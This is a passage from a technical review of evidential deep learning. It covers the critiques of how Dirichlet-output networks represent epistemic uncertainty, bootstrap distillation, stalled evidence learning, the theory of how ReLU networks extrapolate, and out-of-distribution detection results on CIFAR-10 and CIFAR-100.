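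Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet itself contributes anything by replacing the KL divergence with a squared error between the logarithms of the parameters and the logarithms of their targets. The models detected unfamiliar images about as well as before. Any loss that makes the outputs large on familiar inputs seems to be enough, which supports the energy interpretation. But the correspondence is only partial for models trained without outliers, because their loss has no counterpart to the penalty on outliers.

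### Does the count measure epistemic uncertainty?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had raised related doubts in 2022. They proposed that a faithful model's epistemic uncertainty should decrease on average as the sample grows, and that with infinite data its distribution should shrink to a point mass, meaning complete certainty about the class probabilities. They argued that Posterior Network's loss fails to meet these requirements for several settings of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the output that minimizes the loss is a point mass from the start, with a large $\lambda$ it never becomes one, and with a small positive $\lambda$ the uncertainty supposedly does not decrease as it should.

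Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the claims about large and small $\lambda$. The proofs take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0, when it is $-\infty$. A value of 0 would make complete certainty look more spread out than complete ignorance, because the flat Dirichlet for ten classes has a differential entropy of −12.8. The loss subtracts $\lambda$ times the entropy, so with the correct value it is infinite at a point mass for any positive $\lambda$. According to Shen and colleagues, the claim about small $\lambda$ then fails, while the claim about large $\lambda$ becomes stronger, because the output never shrinks to a point mass for any positive $\lambda$. The correction removes one of the arguments, but the main criticism still holds.

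In 2023 Bengs and colleagues asked whether any loss could do better. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Proper scoring rules exist for ordinary probabilities, but Bengs and colleagues argued that virtually none exist for distributions over probabilities. For example, suppose one coin is known to land heads 60% of the time, while another is equally likely to have a 40% or an 80% chance of heads. Both land heads on a single toss with probability 0.6, so a score based on single tosses cannot reward a forecaster for telling the coins apart.

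Shen and colleagues reply that this result covers only losses whose score depends on labels drawn from the distribution that the model should learn. A KL divergence to a known target distribution is a different kind of objective and can work. This is a good defence of methods with a meaningful target, but it does little to defend the standard losses, which use only labels. Shen and colleagues' own theorem shows that the target of these losses is an artefact of $\lambda$.

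*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a meaningful target for evidential models to approximate, called the reference distribution. This is the distribution of predictions for one input that would result from drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary classifier on each. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which training set was drawn.

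They prove that for any source of data there is some $\lambda$ and some input for which the evidential output differs from the reference. This result alone is weak, because a designer might choose a different $\lambda$, but an example shows why tuning $\lambda$ cannot solve the problem in general. If an input recurs 50 times in the training set, a very flexible classifier predicts the class shares among the input's 50 labels. Across training sets, the share of class $k$ has variance $\eta_k(1-\eta_k)/50$. The variance of a Dirichlet is $\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)/(S+1)$, so matching the reference requires $S = 49$. An input that recurs 5,000 times requires $S = 4{,}999$. One value of $\lambda$ gives the same $S$ for both inputs, so it can be right for at most one of them.

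Jürgens and colleagues describe the regularizer as imposing a total uncertainty budget, set by $\lambda$, that the model spreads over the training points. Some evidential losses depend only on the mean prediction. Without a regularizer, these losses leave the amount of evidence arbitrary, because parameters of 9 and 1 give the same loss as 900 and 100. If the loss instead averages over the Dirichlet, as in the formula at the start of this section, a point mass minimizes the unregularized loss.

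Jürgens and colleagues checked these predictions in a simulation with two classes and a single input variable. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of one class varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They estimated the reference distribution by drawing 100 training sets. The regularized evidential models deviated substantially from the reference distribution for samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 points, especially where there were no training data. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.5 made little difference to the mismatch. Without regularization, the parameters of models trained with the averaged loss were still growing after 15,000 epochs, and the parameters of models trained with the loss that depends only on the mean varied widely between runs on the same data. The problem is much simpler than image classification, but only a simulation allows researchers to draw as many training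 sets as they need.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, offers a criterion that does not require new training sets. It applies to a two-class model that reports a distribution over the probability of class 1 for each input. The model is epistemically calibrated if, for every distribution it reports, the actual share of class 1 among the inputs that receive that distribution equals the distribution's mean. Equivalently, the reported variance must equal the expected squared difference between the true share and a probability drawn from the distribution. Hoarau proves that in such a model the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. If two inputs both have a mean of 0.8 but very different evidence counts, the model's top choice is right equally often for both.

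An evidential model can satisfy this criterion with any variance as long as its mean is right, because the expected squared difference is the variance plus the squared error of the mean. For two classes with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\nu = 100$, the best evidential output has parameters 91 and 11, a reported variance of 0.00093 and a required variance of 0.00100. It nearly passes, even though its variance would be the same after a hundred examples or a million. Hoarau's experiments cover Bayesian models, ensembles and dropout (which switches off random parts of a network), but not evidential networks. The criterion also assumes that test inputs come from one distribution and have correct labels, so it does not test whether the evidence count falls for a photograph of something outside every class.

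A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, so it can reach a high AUROC without faithful uncertainty. Supporters of evidential models give this answer to much of the criticism above. Jürgens and colleagues themselves accept it and suggest that it probably explains why the models do well at OOD detection. Shen and colleagues also still consider them efficient detectors. But a loss without outliers doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right. A fixed alarm threshold is also more fragile than a ranking. In the table above, a familiar input has a vacuity of 0.23 or 0.003 depending on $\lambda$, so a threshold chosen for one model may be useless for another.

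### Tying the count to disagreement between models

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single trained network, because training one network gives no information about how much its predictions would have differed with other training data. They propose training many networks, measuring how much the networks disagree, and then training one evidential network to reproduce that disagreement, a technique called distillation. Earlier versions of this technique copied ensembles of networks with different random starting points, or a single network with dropout.

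Shen and colleagues' version, Bootstrap Distillation, trains 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data. Each classifier then predicts class probabilities for every training image. By minimizing the forward KL divergence, the evidential network learns to output a Dirichlet distribution under which an image's 100 predictions are likely.

The evidence count now measures how closely the classifiers agree. Suppose they give one of two classes an average probability of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A Dirichlet with that mean and variance has $S = 399$. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it has $S = 3$, barely above the value of 2 for no evidence. With more training data, the classifiers agree more closely, so the count should rise. Shen and colleagues confirmed that the measured uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, whereas it had stayed nearly constant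 in the standard models. The distilled models also did well in their detection benchmarks, particularly on the harder dataset.

Training 100 classifiers gives up much of the computational saving that made evidential models attractive, although the finished model still needs only a single pass. Training fewer would take less computation, but detection improved as Shen and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 100.

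Distillation also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because the evidential network copies the classifiers only on training inputs and its loss still has no term for unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect copy would help only if the classifiers disagreed on unfamiliar inputs, which Shen and colleagues explicitly assume. If all 100 classifiers treat a large circle as a sign of the digit 0, they will agree that the letter O is a 0, and the evidence count will be high.

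### Too little evidence on familiar inputs

A detector also fails if the evidence count is low where it should be high. Theorem 5.1 gives the best possible output, but training may never reach it. Pandey and Yu (2023) showed in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* that training can get stuck at zero evidence.

Networks learn by following the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when an output changes. If $o_k$ is the network's raw output for class $k$ and an activation function turns it into evidence $e_k$, the chain rule gives

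$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}\cdot\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial o_k}$$

With ReLU, every negative $o_k$ becomes zero evidence, and the last factor is 0. If this happens for all classes, the sample has no effect on the weights, even though it is labeled. Updates from other samples may still happen to change the shared weights enough to make one of its outputs positive. Two common alternatives are softplus, $\ln(1+e^{o_k})$, and the exponential, $e^{o_k}$. Neither reaches zero evidence, but their gradients shrink as they approach it. At $o_k = -1$ the last factor is 0.27 for softplus and 0.37 for the exponential, and at $o_k = -5$ it is about 0.007 for both.

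The penalty on misleading evidence does not help, because it never rewards evidence for the correct class. It can even make things worse by driving the evidence for a misclassified sample to zero. Sensoy and colleagues introduced the penalty gradually because of this risk.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated the problem by training a small evidential network on four handwritten digits, using ReLU and the squared-error loss without the penalty. The network soon classified two of the digits correctly, but the evidence for the other two fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of the 100 iterations. An ordinary softmax network learned all four within a few iterations.

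On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they found that after 200 epochs all 50,000 training images had a vacuity of at least 0.99 with ReLU, compared with 59% with softplus and 97% with the exponential. The last figure is surprising, because Pandey and Yu prove that the exponential gives the largest gradients when the raw outputs are negative. Larger gradients evidently did not outweigh the penalty, which was at full strength in this test. A detector based on vacuity can do little in such a model, since an unfamiliar image can hardly score higher than the familiar ones.

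They add a term that rewards evidence for the correct class, $-u\ln e_y$, where $e_y$ is that evidence and $u$ is the vacuity, which training treats as a fixed weight. With the exponential, the gradient of this term is $-u$, so it is strongest at zero evidence and fades as evidence accumulates. The share of CIFAR-100 training images with a vacuity of at least 0.99 dropped to 0.06%, although about a third still had a vacuity of roughly 0.91 or more. Test accuracy with the squared-error loss rose from 43% to 76%.

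Raising evidence on familiar images could also raise it on unfamiliar ones, because the new term, like the rest of the loss, is computed only on training samples. Pandey and Yu measured the average vacuity of exponential models on CIFAR-100 (familiar) and on images of house numbers (unfamiliar). The new term lowered vacuity from 0.32 to 0.27 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.77 to 0.76 on the house numbers. The gap therefore widened slightly, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.883. The term mainly improves learning, and its benefit for detection was small where the exponential model already worked.

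Pandey and colleagues later extended the idea to a wider family of activation functions, with corresponding regularizers. They trace the stalled learning to the activation functions, whose gradients almost vanish when evidence is low. They stress that the penalty on misleading evidence is meant to keep uncertainty high at class boundaries and far from the training data. They applied the method to few-shot classification, in which a model must learn new classes from a handful of examples, and to restoring degraded photographs of faces.

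## Theory: evidence far from the training data

The loss does not determine a network's output on unfamiliar inputs, but the network's architecture partly does. In a common type of network, the outputs change linearly with distance in every direction once the input is far enough from the training data. The slopes determine whether the evidence count falls or grows.

### Why the outputs end up on a straight line

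Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. For any given input, some units are on and pass their sum through unchanged, while the others are off and output zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the network does nothing but multiply by fixed weights and add constants, so its outputs are

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

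The matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ depend only on the pattern. Functions of this form are affine, and a ReLU network is piecewise affine because it switches between finitely many of them. The same holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections, pooling or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $t$ moves it outwards along a ray. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex region, so the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region can therefore never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the outputs are $t(Vx) + a$, so they are linear in $t$.

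This argument does not show how far out the last region begins. In the examples in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), predictions became linear soon after the input left the range of the training data, and the paper proves that the predictions of two-layer networks converge rapidly to a line.

### Softmax confidence and other scores

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this property to prove that softmax confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray. They assume that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, meaning that no two classes have the same slopes. They consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

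The proof depends on the gap between logits. If two classes have logits of $0.5t$ and $0.3t$, the gap is $0.2t$. The first class gets a probability of 0.88 at $t = 10$ and 0.99995 at $t = 50$. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant, but the probability still approaches 1 as $t$ grows. With a constant of 10, it reaches 0.99995 at $t = 500$.

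Ulmer and Cinà (*Know Your Limits*, 2020) extended the argument to scores that combine several networks, such as ensembles or repeated passes with dropout. They let one feature of the input grow while the others stay fixed. If no network's $V$ has a zero entry in the region where the input ends up, then the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the predictive entropy and the mutual information all approach fixed values.

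The assumption fails where a class boundary runs parallel to the growing feature, because moving along that boundary does not change the prediction. In one two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a matrix with a zero entry.

The fixed level can still be high. Suppose that, far from the training data, three of five networks assign probability 1 to one class and the other two assign probability 1 to a second class. The average prediction is then 0.6 and 0.4, and both predictive entropy and mutual information settle at 0.67 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. An ensemble can therefore still flag distant inputs if its members disagree there. Under the theorem, the score cannot keep rising with distance, but Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs also depends on how often the members agree.

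### From logits to evidence

Neither theorem covers evidential networks, and Ulmer and Cinà list networks with Dirichlet outputs among the possible remedies. The derivation below uses the piecewise-affine property and is not a result from either paper. It applies to a network with ReLU hidden units and a ReLU output, such as the small one in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026).

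Along a ray, the raw output for class $k$ ends up as $s_k t + a_k$, where $s_k$ is the slope. The evidence and vacuity are then

$$e_k(t) = \max(0,\, s_k t + a_k), \qquad \text{vacuity}(t) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k(t)}$$

If any class has a positive slope, its evidence grows without limit and vacuity approaches 0. If all the slopes are negative, the evidence for every class eventually falls to zero, so vacuity is 1 and the detector flags the input. If the largest slope is zero, the evidence count settles at a constant.

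Other output functions produce a similar split. Softplus behaves like ReLU at large positive values and approaches zero at large negative ones. With an exponential output, a positive slope makes the evidence grow exponentially.

An evidential network with a ReLU output has one advantage over softmax far from the training data. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so with slopes of −1 and −3, the first class's probability still approaches 1. With a ReLU output, the same slopes give no evidence for either class. But nothing in the architecture makes negative slopes more likely than positive ones. If each of ten slopes were independently as likely to be positive as negative, all ten would be negative along only about one ray in 1,000. Real slopes are not independent, and the penalty on misleading evidence pushes many outputs down near the training data, so how often a given network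 fails has to be measured.

The choice of score also matters. If two classes have slopes of 3 and 1 and all other classes have negative slopes, the predicted probabilities of those two classes approach 0.75 and 0.25. Maximum probability and entropy then approach moderate values, as they might for an ambiguous familiar input, while vacuity falls to 0.

A one-dimensional problem with two classes shows how an ordinary solution can go wrong. Suppose all training examples of the first class are at $x = 1$ and all examples of the second are at $x = -1$. One network outputs evidence of $\max(0, 20x)$ for the first class and $\max(0, -20x)$ for the second. Another outputs $\max(0, 20 - 20|x-1|)$ and $\max(0, 20 - 20|x+1|)$, which peak at the training points. A ReLU network can represent either solution exactly.

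| $x$ | Evidence, growing | Vacuity, growing | Evidence, peaked | Vacuity, peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.09 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both networks have the same loss because their outputs agree on every training example. With $\nu = 20$, both reach the optimum that Shen and colleagues derived. The point $x = 100$ is 99 times as far from the nearest training example as the midpoint is, but the first network's vacuity there is only about a ninetieth of its value at $x = 1$. Flagging inputs whose vacuity in this network exceeds 0.5 would catch only those within 0.1 of the midpoint. If familiar inputs lay between 0.8 and 1.2 on either side, every input further out would have a lower vacuity than all of them. The AUROC for those distant inputs would then be 0, which is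 worse than guessing.

The KL penalty, which Pandey and colleagues expect to keep uncertainty high far from the data, does not help here. It is zero for both networks, because neither assigns any evidence to a wrong class on the training data.

### Smooth activations and layer normalisation

The theorems cover piecewise-affine networks, but many recent networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which resembles ReLU with a rounded corner. Ulmer and Cinà left this case open. The GELU network measured in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens out on the other. This is a measurement of one network, not a theorem, but it suggests that using a smooth activation function does not remove the problem.

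Layer normalisation makes more difference. It rescales the activations within a layer to a standard mean and spread, which removes most of the information about how large the input was. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. Without it, a fully connected ReLU network's expected output always grows without limit for some training set. In the paper's tests on one-dimensional functions, ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units continued the trend from the edge of the training data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

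Bounding the outputs would stop evidence from growing indefinitely, but it would not make evidence fall. If total evidence levelled off at 40 in a ten-class problem, vacuity would stay at 0.2 however unfamiliar the input became.

### What density-based counts guarantee

Natural Posterior Network computes its evidence count as a budget multiplied by a density, and a density that integrates to 1 must become small almost everywhere at large distances. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, for almost any input $x$, the evidence count at $tx$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. The theorem requires a ReLU encoder, independent rows in the matrix $V$ that the encoder applies in each linear region, and a density with bounded derivatives.

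The encoder's output also eventually moves along a straight line, so the latent point moves steadily away to infinity. If the density stayed above some fixed level at points ever further out, its bounded slope would keep it high in a small ball around each point. Infinitely many such balls would together contain a probability greater than 1, which is impossible, so the density must fall to zero.

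The conditions are reasonable for the models that Charpentier and colleagues tested. Their encoders use leaky ReLU, which is also piecewise affine. They prove directly that the density vanishes at infinity for mixtures of normal distributions and for the radial flows used in many of their models. For their other type of flow, this result depends on the assumption about derivatives.

They remark in their appendix that if the rows are independent, moving the input in any direction changes the latent point, but this is true only if the latent space has as many dimensions as the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and their latent spaces have at most 32 dimensions, so in each region at least 3,040 independent directions leave the latent point unchanged. The theorem still holds because rays in exactly those directions make up a negligible share of all rays. However, changing a familiar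 image along one of these directions, without leaving the region, does not change the evidence count.

Many unfamiliar inputs near the data therefore fall outside the guarantee. Charpentier and colleagues expect a model that classifies shapes to miss a change of colour if its latent space does not represent colour, and they warn of errors on OOD data close to the familiar data. The theorem also allows feature collapse at any finite distance.

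The theory also doesn't give the distance at which the evidence becomes negligible. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, the density is a standard normal curve and the budget is 1,000 pseudo-observations. The evidence count is 399 at the centre, 4.4 at a latent distance of 3 and 0.0015 at a distance of 5. To reach that last count, an input has to move 5 units if the latent point moves one unit for every unit of input, but 500 units if the latent point moves only 0.01.

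*Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) gives an explicit distance, but for predicted probabilities, not an evidence count. The method uses mixtures of normal distributions to estimate one density for familiar inputs and another for outliers. It then blends the classifier's prediction with an even split across the classes, giving the even split more weight where the outlier density is higher relative to the familiar one. Every component of the outlier density is wider than every component of the familiar one, so the even split dominates far from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) makes confidence fall by using a second network that separates familiar inputs from outliers.

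### Bounded inputs and realistic novelty

The main objection to all these theorems is that they concern inputs moving towards infinity, and few unfamiliar inputs are that extreme. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so they cannot grow without limit, and an X-ray shown to a network trained on photographs has values in the same range as the photographs. Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem does not directly apply to images.

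They tested how far from the training data the problem begins. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then moved each result back to the nearest valid image. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence.

| Training set | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, noise-trained | Over 95% confident as valid images, ordinary | Over 95% confident as valid images, noise-trained |
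|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks were thus overconfident on valid images too, though not on natural ones. Scaling uniform noise by a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of its pixel values above 1, and these are set to the maximum, so the image looks badly overexposed. Training on noise nearly eliminated the errors on valid images in three of the four cases but did not remove high confidence further out. This supports the view that training on outliers constrains a network mainly near those outliers.

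Some real inputs lie far from the training data. Computers commonly store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and an engineer who forgets to rescale them feeds the network inputs 255 times too large. This factor is well above the median for all four ordinary networks, although those medians come from noise. Measurements in tables often have no upper limit, and a misplaced decimal point in one laboratory value is close to the case that Ulmer and Cinà analyse.

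Charpentier and colleagues tested inputs that had not been rescaled, using the evidence count as the detection score. On CIFAR-10, AUPR was 94.9% for Natural Posterior Network, 92.3% for Posterior Network and 38.3% for a Prior Network trained with house numbers as outliers. On measurements of electric motors, both density-based models scored 100%, and a Prior Network trained with random noise as outliers scored 23.6%. These results match the theory, since the density-based counts fell on inputs far from the training data but the Prior Networks' directly computed counts did not reliably fall.

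For less extreme inputs, networks appear to behave better than the theorems might suggest. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, examined eight datasets with several kinds of shift, including corrupted photographs and sketches. As inputs became less familiar, predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best single prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier with ten equally common classes, that constant is a probability of 0.1 for each class, so confidence falls. These results don't contradict Hein and colleagues, because the inputs become less familiar without growing in size indefinitely.

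Kang and colleagues did not test evidential losses, but the best constant output for such a loss is easy to calculate. For the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed with a KL regularizer, it is $\alpha_k = 1 + \nu/K$ for every class. With ten equally common classes and $\nu = 100$, each parameter is 11 and vacuity is 0.09, the same as on a familiar image. For the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues, with its penalty at full weight, the best constant output has only about 0.1 units of evidence in total, which gives a vacuity of 0.99. If a network's output drifted all the way to the best constant, its maximum probability would fall to 0.1 under either kind of loss, but its evidence would fall almost to zero only under the original loss. Under the others, the evidence would be the same as on a familiar image.

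## How well evidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images

Theory does not settle whether a network's evidence falls on ordinary unfamiliar images, so researchers have to measure it. They train a network on one dataset of small images, show it a second dataset, and check whether a score computed from the Dirichlet is higher on the second. These scores separate the two datasets well when the training set has ten classes of photographs, but much less well when it has a hundred.

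### The founding tests

Sensoy and colleagues ran two tests of this kind in 2018. In the first, they trained LeNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on notMNIST, which contains letters. In the second, they trained a larger LeNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested it on the other five (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer). The second test is harder because cats look like dogs, deer look like horses and cars look like trucks.

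The paper compares the evidential network with an ordinary softmax network, dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. On familiar images, the evidential network was about as accurate as the other methods. It scored 99.3% on the digits and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, where the best of the others reached 84% and the ordinary network 76%. On unfamiliar images, its predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of any other method in both tests. The paper's claim of "unprecedented success" is based on this result.

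The results are entropy curves for the unfamiliar images only, with no AUROC or other single figure. High entropy on the letters doesn't show that entropy separates them from the digits. For example, a network that output one unit of evidence for some class on every image could still classify every digit correctly. Its entropy would be 2.27 nats, out of a possible 2.30, on letters and digits alike, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

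The real network was almost certainly better than that. In a separate plot, Sensoy and colleagues kept only the familiar images whose vacuity was below a threshold, and accuracy rose to 100% as they lowered the threshold, so some familiar images must have had low vacuity. But they did not plot vacuity for the unfamiliar images, and predictive entropy tests the evidence count only indirectly.

### A re-run with ten and with a hundred classes

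Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison among evidential methods in 2024 under more uniform conditions. They trained each method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, using the same base networks throughout, and averaged the results over five runs. They tested each model on four unfamiliar sets of 10,000 images, which matched the number of familiar test images:

- house numbers from SVHN;
- pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST;
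- photographs of other objects from TinyImageNet;
- the familiar test images themselves after blurring, shuffling of pixels or a change of contrast.

They scored novelty by mutual information and by differential entropy. Mutual information is a closer test of the evidence count than predictive entropy is. The table gives AUROC by mutual information for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fisher-EDL is a later variant of the original loss, and the last three rows are the distilled models.

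| Trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential loss | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 | 0.929 |
| Belief Matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 | 0.943 |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.913 | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.951 | 0.899 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 | 0.933 |
| Distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 | 0.878 |
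| Bootstrap Distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 | 0.949 |

These are good results, and the models in the first two rows were trained without any unfamiliar images. TinyImageNet is the hardest set for every method, which is expected because it contains photographs of real objects.

An AUROC of 0.863 still allows many false alarms. If both groups of scores followed normal curves of equal width, a detector that caught 80% of the TinyImageNet images would also flag 24% of the familiar images. For house numbers, where the AUROC is 0.962, the false-alarm rate at the same detection rate would be about 5%.

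With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the same methods did far worse:

| Trained on CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential loss | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.505 | 0.669 |
| Belief Matching | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.714 | 0.648 | 0.706 |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.548 | 0.680 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.684 | 0.757 |
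| Distilled dropout | 0.621 | 0.698 | 0.715 | 0.316 | 0.588 |

On TinyImageNet, catching 80% of the unfamiliar images with the original loss would also flag about 48% of the familiar ones. On corrupted images, the original loss does no better than guessing, and the distilled dropout model does worse, usually scoring the corrupted image as more familiar than the clean one. Shen and colleagues found that Bootstrap Distillation and the distilled ensemble had their clearest advantage on this dataset.

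Some differences between rows are too small to rely on. Belief Matching's results on CIFAR-100 varied between runs, by nearly 0.10 on house numbers, so its lead over the original loss there could be due to chance. The drop from ten classes to a hundred is much larger than this variation.

The usual distinction between near and far out-of-distribution images does not explain the drop. Images with shuffled pixels are very different from photographs, but with the original loss this corrupted set was the easiest of the four to detect for CIFAR-10 and the hardest for CIFAR-100.

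A more likely explanation is that the familiar images had less evidence. The original model classified 89.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 62.9% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Its loss rewards low evidence on images that it cannot classify, so many familiar images may have had so little evidence that unfamiliar images could not score lower. Pandey and Yu saw an extreme case in which nearly every CIFAR-100 training image had almost no evidence.

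Shen and colleagues also tested how well the models could detect their own mistakes on familiar images, and the results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, the original model detected its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.845 using predictive entropy, far above its 0.669 for detecting unfamiliar images. The two results use different scores, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to have been better at recognising difficult images than unfamiliar ones.

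Accuracy can't be the only factor, though. Belief Matching classified only 54.3% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, but it detected unfamiliar images at least as well on average. The design of the networks may matter too. To treat all methods alike, Shen and colleagues compressed each image to 6 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100 before computing evidence. Twelve numbers are few for separating a hundred classes from each other and from unfamiliar images, so a network with a wider bottleneck might do better.

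### How much evidence to ask for

In the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed, the regularizer's weight $\lambda$ sets the target evidence for familiar inputs at about $1/\lambda$ units. To test how $\lambda$ affects detection, they trained models on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and averaged AUROC over the four unfamiliar sets. Smaller values of $\lambda$ generally gave better detection.

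If the model is an energy detector, a higher target evidence count on familiar images leaves more room for the count to fall on unfamiliar ones. With ten classes, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 reduces the target vacuity from 0.5 to 0.001.

The best detector in this experiment used the smallest $\lambda$, at which the network's target is 10,000 pseudo-observations for a clear photograph of a ship. Shen and colleagues had about 4,000 training images of ships after setting aside a fifth of the data for validation, so this detector's evidence made the least sense as a literal count of examples.

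A small $\lambda$ also makes a fixed alarm threshold harder to use. Evidence could fall from 10,000 units on familiar images to 100 on an unfamiliar one, and vacuity would still be only 0.09. Anyone deploying such a model would have to set the threshold from its scores on held-out familiar images.

### Later variants of the original loss

Researchers have proposed many changes to the original method since 2018, usually claiming better detection. One is Fisher-EDL, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023 as I-EDL. It weights the squared error by the Dirichlet's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to changes in its parameters. It multiplies the error for class $k$ by $\psi'(\alpha_k)$, where $\psi'$ is the derivative of the digamma function. This factor is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and 0.025 for a class with 40 units, so training concentrates on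 classes with little evidence so far.

The re-run is useful because it comes from outside the original team. In the tables above, Fisher-EDL was worse than the plain loss on all four unfamiliar sets with CIFAR-10, and only 0.011 better on average with CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues used the settings that Deng and colleagues recommend, though their compressed networks may not have suited the method.

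Re-EDL, the method in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, simplifies the training objective and makes the prior weight $W$ tunable. With $K$ classes and equal base rates, the parameters become $\alpha_k = e_k + W/K$. Suppose a network outputs 4 units of evidence for one of ten classes and none for the others. With the usual $W = 10$, the top probability is $5/14 = 0.36$ and the vacuity is 0.71. With $W = 1$, the top probability is $4.1/5 = 0.82$ and the vacuity is 0.2.

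Vacuity is $W/(E+W)$, where $E$ is the total evidence, and it falls as $E$ rises whatever the value of $W$. Changing $W$ in a trained network therefore does not change the ranking of images by vacuity or the resulting AUROC. Changing $W$ can improve detection by vacuity only through its effect on training.

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original loss puts no limit on evidence for the correct class, so the network learns to act as an amplifier and assigns very large amounts of evidence even to random noise. The first of the paper's two changes replaces the penalty on misleading evidence with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet, weighted by a constant $\beta$. For an unambiguous image in a ten-class problem, the squared error and variance add up to $108/(S(S+1))$, while the penalty grows with the evidence. The total loss is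 lowest at about 38 units of evidence for $\beta = 0.01$ and about 480 for $\beta = 0.0001$. The paper scores images by vacuity.

This is the squared-error loss that Shen and colleagues had analysed, so the designer again sets the evidence count on familiar images, this time by choosing $\beta$.

The second part changes the last layer. Each class has a prototype, a vector $r_k$ that the network learns, and the evidence depends on the angle between this vector and the image's feature vector $\hat{x}$:

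$$e_k = \mathrm{softplus}\big(\gamma(\cos(\hat{x}, r_k) - m)\big)$$

The cosine cannot exceed 1, so once training has fixed the scale $\gamma$ and the margin $m$, no image can receive more than $\mathrm{softplus}(\gamma(1-m))$ units of evidence for a class. With $\gamma = 20$ and $m = 0.2$, the ceiling is about 16. This stops evidence from growing without limit far from the data, but an unfamiliar image can still receive high evidence if its features point in the same direction as a prototype.

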